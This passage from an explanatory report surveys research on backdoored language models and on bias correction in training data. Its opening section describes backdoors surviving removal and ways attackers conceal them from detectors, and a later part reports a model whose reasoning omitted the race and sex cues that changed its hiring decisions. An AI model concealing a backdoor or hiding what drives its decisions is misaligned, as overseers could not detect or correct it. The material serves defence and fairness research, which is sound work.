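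A backdoor may remain in a model even if it rarely works after an attempt to remove it. Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor had almost no effect after preference tuning on clean data, but it worked when they poisoned a small part of the tuning data. A good test of a removal method would therefore include a later round of poisoned training.

### Attackers who know the defence

Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, but did not test, that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger, which would leave their scanner with no near misses to use. Hughes and colleagues tried a related kind of concealment. They trained poisoned models to match a clean model's internal activity and output on ordinary prompts.

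Concealing the backdoors made some of them less effective. Hidden backdoors that made a model's answers negative still worked about 68% of the time, excluding the largest model, which had 8 billion parameters. Those that made models comply with harmful requests worked only 9% of the time, compared with 39% without concealment. In the largest model, neither kind worked and general ability fell by about half. The researchers did not report how many of the working hidden backdoors a detector would miss.

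*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found a similar trade-off in models that write by filling in blanks instead of adding one word after another. Its method finds the trigger and then retrains the model on 512 ordinary prompts. Across 12 groups of tests, the average attack success rate fell from 95% to 1%, with almost no change in the quality of normal answers. The researchers then tried to hide the backdoor by penalising the poisoned model during training if the trigger changed its initial predictions. In one setting, this cut the attack's success rate from 82% to 6%. The method also worked when the trigger was an ordinary word. With "please", "given" or "function" as the trigger, it detected every backdoor case at a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones.

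## Correcting biased data, and where this conflicts with security

Bias in genuine records calls for different corrections from those used against planted data, and the right one depends on the cause.

### Choosing a correction

When a label measures the wrong thing, the developer needs a better one, such as the mix of cost and health that the hospital product's maker tried. If the data leaves people out, the developer needs to collect more data about them, which a lender can do by approving some applicants at random. Both corrections add information that the original data lacked, so they are usually worth trying first. They can also be slow, because a lender has to wait to see whether borrowers repay.

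Other corrections use the data already collected. Reweighting makes some records count for more in training, which suits data where unfair decisions or patchy recording have left one group with too few positive labels. A constraint during training limits the program to models that treat groups equally by some chosen measure. Adjusting thresholds gives each group its own cutoff without changing the model, which suits scores that are consistently too low for one group. In the earlier hospital example, group B's cost was 0.7 times its need, so a cutoff of 5.6 for that group would admit patients at a need of 8, as in group A. But finding this ratio requires at least some data on need.

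An audit by group measures error rates separately for each group. It doesn't correct the errors, but developers can use it to see which groups a fault affects and whether a correction has only moved the errors to another group.

Equal figures for two groups are weak evidence that a correction has worked. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) compared four ways of adjusting data before training. One of them, Learned Fair Representations, raised the share of positive labels in a German credit dataset from 70% to 100%. A model trained on the result could treat all groups equally by approving everybody.

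### Reweighting step by step

The usual formula, from Kamiran and Calders, gives each record a weight that depends on its group g and its label y:

w(g, y) = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

P(g, y) is the share of records with group g and label y. The numerator is what this share would be if labels were independent of group.

Suppose a firm has 1,000 job applications. Group A has 350 positive labels among 700 records (50%), and group B has 60 among 300 (20%), so 41% of all the labels are positive. The weights for the positive records are

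w(A, positive) = 0.70 × 0.41 / 0.35 = 0.82

w(B, positive) = 0.30 × 0.41 / 0.06 = 2.05

The negative records get weights of 1.18 in group A and 0.7375 in group B. Group A's positive records now count as 287 out of 700, and group B's as 123 out of 300. Both groups now have a positive rate of 41%, and no label has changed.

This repairs the data if the two groups were equally good and managers wrongly rejected 63 people from group B and wrongly accepted 63 from group A. Even then, the weights can't identify the 63 people from group B who were wrongly rejected. They only make the 60 accepted people from that group count about twice as much. If the managers accepted people from group B only when they had been to a famous university, the model may learn to value famous universities even more. If the groups were equally good but group A's labels were right, the true rate is 50% in both groups and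 the weighted rate is too low for both.

### When reweighting hides something

Now suppose the labels are accurate diagnoses of a disease that really is more common in group A. If a simple model adds up weighted inputs, including group membership, and fits the data well, reweighting multiplies the estimated odds of disease by 0.82/1.18 ≈ 0.69 in group A and by 2.05/0.7375 ≈ 2.78 in group B. Someone in group A with a true risk of 60% gets an estimate of 51%, while someone in group B with a true risk of 30% gets 54% and would go ahead in the queue.

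*Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of harm in 3,000 rounds of simulated data with accurate labels. In one set-up, a fifth of the people belonged to a group in which 13.5% had the condition, compared with 10% of everyone else. Reweighting raised the share of cases the model missed in the smaller group from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. The gap between the groups shrank from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1, but about three-quarters of this reduction came from missing more cases in the smaller group. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so a developer who checked only accuracy and the gap would have considered the correction a success.

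Small groups suffer most because the weights move every group's rate towards the overall rate, which is closest to the largest group's. When the higher-rate group was the majority, its share of missed cases rose by only 2.0 points.

It can be hard to know whether a difference between groups in the data is real or an error. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of depression after childbirth in the United States, where women from ethnic minorities are less likely to get screening or treatment. If the records undercount their cases, reweighting may partly correct the error. But if these women really have a higher rate and the records show it, reweighting makes the model miss more of their cases. A hospital can't tell which is true from the records alone, though it could screen a random sample from each group. *FairBalance* (2021) proposes different weights, intended to equalise error rates,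 but in the hiring example they would set both groups' weighted rates to 50%, which raises the same question.

Reweighting also doesn't correct a bad label. Applied to the hospital's cost records, it would give both groups the same share of expensive patients, but the model would still rank people within each group by cost. A very ill patient who can't get to a clinic would rank below a healthier one who can, and the equal shares would make this harder to notice.

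### What a constraint can recover

A fairness constraint can sometimes correct for unfair labels. Equal opportunity, for example, requires a model to accept the same share of qualified applicants from each group. Suppose managers rejected a random half of group B's qualified applicants, who were then recorded as unqualified. Those still recorded as qualified are typical of all the group's qualified applicants, so the share of them that the model accepts is a fair estimate of the share it accepts overall from the group's qualified applicants. Raising that share to group A's level offsets the managers' rejections. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proves that equal opportunity can recover the right model from this kind of bias and from some kinds of under-representation.

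The result depends on how the bias arose. If the managers had mainly rejected group B applicants who were parents, the remaining applicants in that group would not be typical. Equalised odds, a closely related constraint, also requires the model to wrongly accept the same share of unqualified people in each group. It would give the wrong result in this example, because many of the people recorded as unqualified in group B are actually qualified.

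### Instructions to language models

A company that uses a finished language model can't reweight its training data, but it can instruct the model to ignore race and sex. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested four such instructions on résumés that differed only in signs of the candidate's race or sex. When the prompt simply asked the model to screen a candidate, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. When they added an employer's name, location and a description of its culture, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared despite the same instructions. Mistral Small's racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. The gaps favoured Black candidates and women, the same direction that Gao and colleagues found in most recent models.

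Asking three commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap in one of these tests, but the gap returned when the prompt said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's race or sex changed, but its reasoning never mentioned either, so reading it would not have revealed the bias.

Instructions can also affect more than bias. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), asking models to explain themselves made them 15% less likely to hire when names indicated the candidate's sex, and 26% less likely when pronouns did. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found no prompting strategy that worked consistently across models.

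### Changes to internal representations

Karvonen and Marks also edited the models' internal activity. At each step of its calculation, a language model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, v. The researchers compared the average lists for the two races, and separately for the two sexes, to find the direction u along which they differed. They then changed every list to

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

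Here v · u is the list's position along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If those averages were 3 and 1, the edit would set every list's position along u to 2 and change nothing else.

Editing the four downloadable models this way cut the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was a college alumni group. The models' scores on a test of general knowledge fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, and their average acceptance rates changed by up to 1.8 points. A company that can only send messages to a chatbot would have to ask the developer to make such an edit. The tests covered only two races and two sexes, and left out detailed job descriptions.

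Other internal edits have done much less well. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tried four methods on ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, each time targeting bias about race, religion, sex or profession. They scored the results with

score = coherence × min(s, 100 − s) / 50

where s is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a stereotyped sentence to one that contradicts the stereotype. Coherence is the percentage in which it prefers a relevant sentence to an irrelevant one. The targeted score improved significantly in only 20.6% of the experiments, and scores for the other kinds of bias worsened significantly in 31.5% of the checks.

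A worse score doesn't always mean more prejudice. A model with a coherence of 90 and an s of 60 scores 72. If an edit removes the preference entirely but lowers coherence to 70, the score falls to 70. Measured by stereotyping alone, BiasEdit, which changes the model's parameters, reduced the targeted bias in 72.5% of runs. It learned from the same collection of sentences that Chand and colleagues used for testing, which may have helped. Instructions reduced the bias in 45% of runs, and two ways of deleting a direction from the model's internal activity did so in 42.5% and 35%.

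These results probably differ from Karvonen and Marks's for several reasons. Chand and colleagues used smaller models and judged sentences rather than hiring decisions. They also deleted the direction completely. Karvonen and Marks had found that this could badly damage some models, so they used the midpoint instead.

Studies disagree about how correcting one kind of bias affects others. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) found that training models against gender bias improved their overall results but made them worse on disability, sexual orientation and physical appearance when a question was ambiguous. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) found that correcting small, older models for gender and race also shifted their scores on religion, nationality and several other subjects, mostly for the better. One model's preference for stereotyped sentences fell from 58% to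 46%, overshooting the ideal of 50%.

### Filters that remove small groups

Correcting bias often means giving more influence to records from small groups, while many defences against poisoning remove whatever looks unusual. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) showed that these aims can clash badly. One task was to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs, in which blond men were rare. The team planted backdoor examples in 1% of the training set and applied a filter that discards outliers.

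The filter stopped the backdoor, but it also removed genuine pictures of the rare group. Accuracy on the worst-served group was 40.5%, compared with 54.8% when the researchers kept the filter from removing that group's pictures. Keeping those pictures raised the backdoor's success rate only from 0.1% to 0.3%. Overall accuracy was about 94% in both cases.

Methods that help small groups can make the opposite mistake and boost planted examples too. Just Train Twice, for example, trains a model, collects the examples it gets wrong, and repeats them many times when training a second model. It picked out 96.7% of the blond men and 99.9% of the planted pictures. The backdoor then worked 97.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% when the researchers kept the planted pictures out of the repeated set. Combining such a method with the filter didn't solve the problem, because a strict filter left too few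 genuine rare examples to repeat and a lenient one left enough planted examples to do harm.

### How constraints help an attacker

A fairness constraint can also magnify the effect of planted data. Suppose the model in the reweighting example accepts 90% of the qualified applicants in each group, and the firm requires equal opportunity. An attacker adds 30 clearly unqualified applications to group B with the label "qualified". The model rejects them all, so it accepts only 54 of the 90 applicants labeled qualified in group B, or 60%. One way to restore equality is to accept only 60% of the qualified applicants in group A too, which means turning away 105 more qualified people. Without the constraint, the model could have rejected the 30 applications without changing its other decisions. Reweighting has a similar weakness, since a planted positive record in group B would count for about two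 and a half times as much as one in group A.

In *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tested this on the COMPAS records with models trained under equalised odds. The attacker knew the clean data, the type of model and the constraint, and added one record for every ten clean ones. In the weaker form of the attack, the attacker could choose which real records to add but not alter them. The most effective attack put most of the added records in the smallest subgroup, Black defendants with the less common label.

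Chang and colleagues measured the largest difference in error rates between races on new data. For a constrained model, it was 0.06 without an attack and 0.37 with one. For an unconstrained model, it was 0.21 without an attack and 0.26 with one designed for such models. Under attack, the constraint therefore made the model less fair than an unconstrained one. The test favored the attacker, because the researchers had taken the hardest records out of the clean data and made them available for the attack.

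Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, prove that some of this harm is unavoidable in the worst case. In their model, each record has a probability α of falling into the hands of an attacker who knows everything about the data and the learning method and can replace the record with anything. Let P₀ be the smaller group's share of the population. For any learning method there is a problem on which, at least half the time, the attacker leaves accuracy at its best possible level but widens the gap in positive decisions by at least

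α / (2P₀)

or by 1 if that is smaller. With α at 1%, this is 5 percentage points for a group that makes up 10% of the population and 25 points for one that makes up 2%.

Collecting more data doesn't help. The proof uses two possible worlds that differ only in a few rare records. The attacker adds mirror images of those records until both worlds produce the same data. A learning method must then treat both worlds the same way, even though the model that is fair in one is unfair in the other. Konstantinov and Lampert built these problems to be as hard as possible, so the formula describes what can happen in the worst case rather than what usually happens.

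### Letting chance decide some cases

*On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2023) considers the same attacker but allows the model some randomness. The model applies its usual rule with probability 1 − p, and otherwise outputs yes with probability q, where p and q can differ between groups.

Suppose α is 1%, group B is 10% of the population, and the constraint requires equal shares of positive decisions. The attacker can shift group B's apparent share by at most

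0.01 / (0.99 × 0.10 + 0.01) ≈ 0.09

The model can cancel this by randomly changing about 9% of its decisions in group B, which is 0.9% of all decisions. Without randomness, it might have to switch to a much worse rule. Blum and colleagues prove that under this constraint the loss of accuracy is at most proportional to α, which matches the best guarantee possible without the constraint.

Under equal opportunity, the loss can grow as √α, so ignoring constants, an α of 1% can cause a loss of 10% rather than 1%. Under equalised odds, which Chang and colleagues used, a tiny amount of planted data can cause a large loss if one group is small enough, even if the model uses randomness.

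These results assume unlimited data, a model that knows everyone's group, and at least one available rule that would satisfy the constraint on clean data. They also guarantee only that the loss of accuracy is limited. The model meets the constraint on the corrupted data, so its decisions about real people may still be unequal. Two people with identical applications could also get different answers, which would be hard to defend in a court or a hospital.

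### Trusted data for every group

The 30 planted applications had so much influence because the firm measured equality on data the attacker could add to. If it measured equality on a separate set of trusted applications, the planted ones could still affect training, but they would no longer make group B's acceptance rate look lower than it was. *FR-Train* (2020) uses a small clean set in a related way, training a model for fairness while checking its predictions against the clean labels.

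The trusted set needs enough people from each group. A random sample of 100 would include only about two people from a group that makes up 2% of the population. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues note that some poisoning defences already rely on 10 to 1,000 clean examples. They suggest balancing the set by group, but acknowledge that this may be difficult. Chance would typically shift a measured acceptance rate of 90% by 3 percentage points in a sample of 100 qualified people from a group, and by 6 points in a sample of 25. The labels must be fair as well as secure, so the prejudiced managers' old decisions can't be used.

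Filters can also be applied to each group separately. A filter that discards the most unusual 5% of 1,000 records could remove every member of a group of 30, but applied within that group, it would remove only one or two. An attack concentrated on that group might then get through, so staff should check the group's suspicious records by hand, which is practical when there are only 30 records in total.

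Audits that compare a system's results across groups also serve both aims. They can reveal ordinary bias as well as the attacks on fairness that Chan and Tong studied, but they can't show which of the two caused a disparity.
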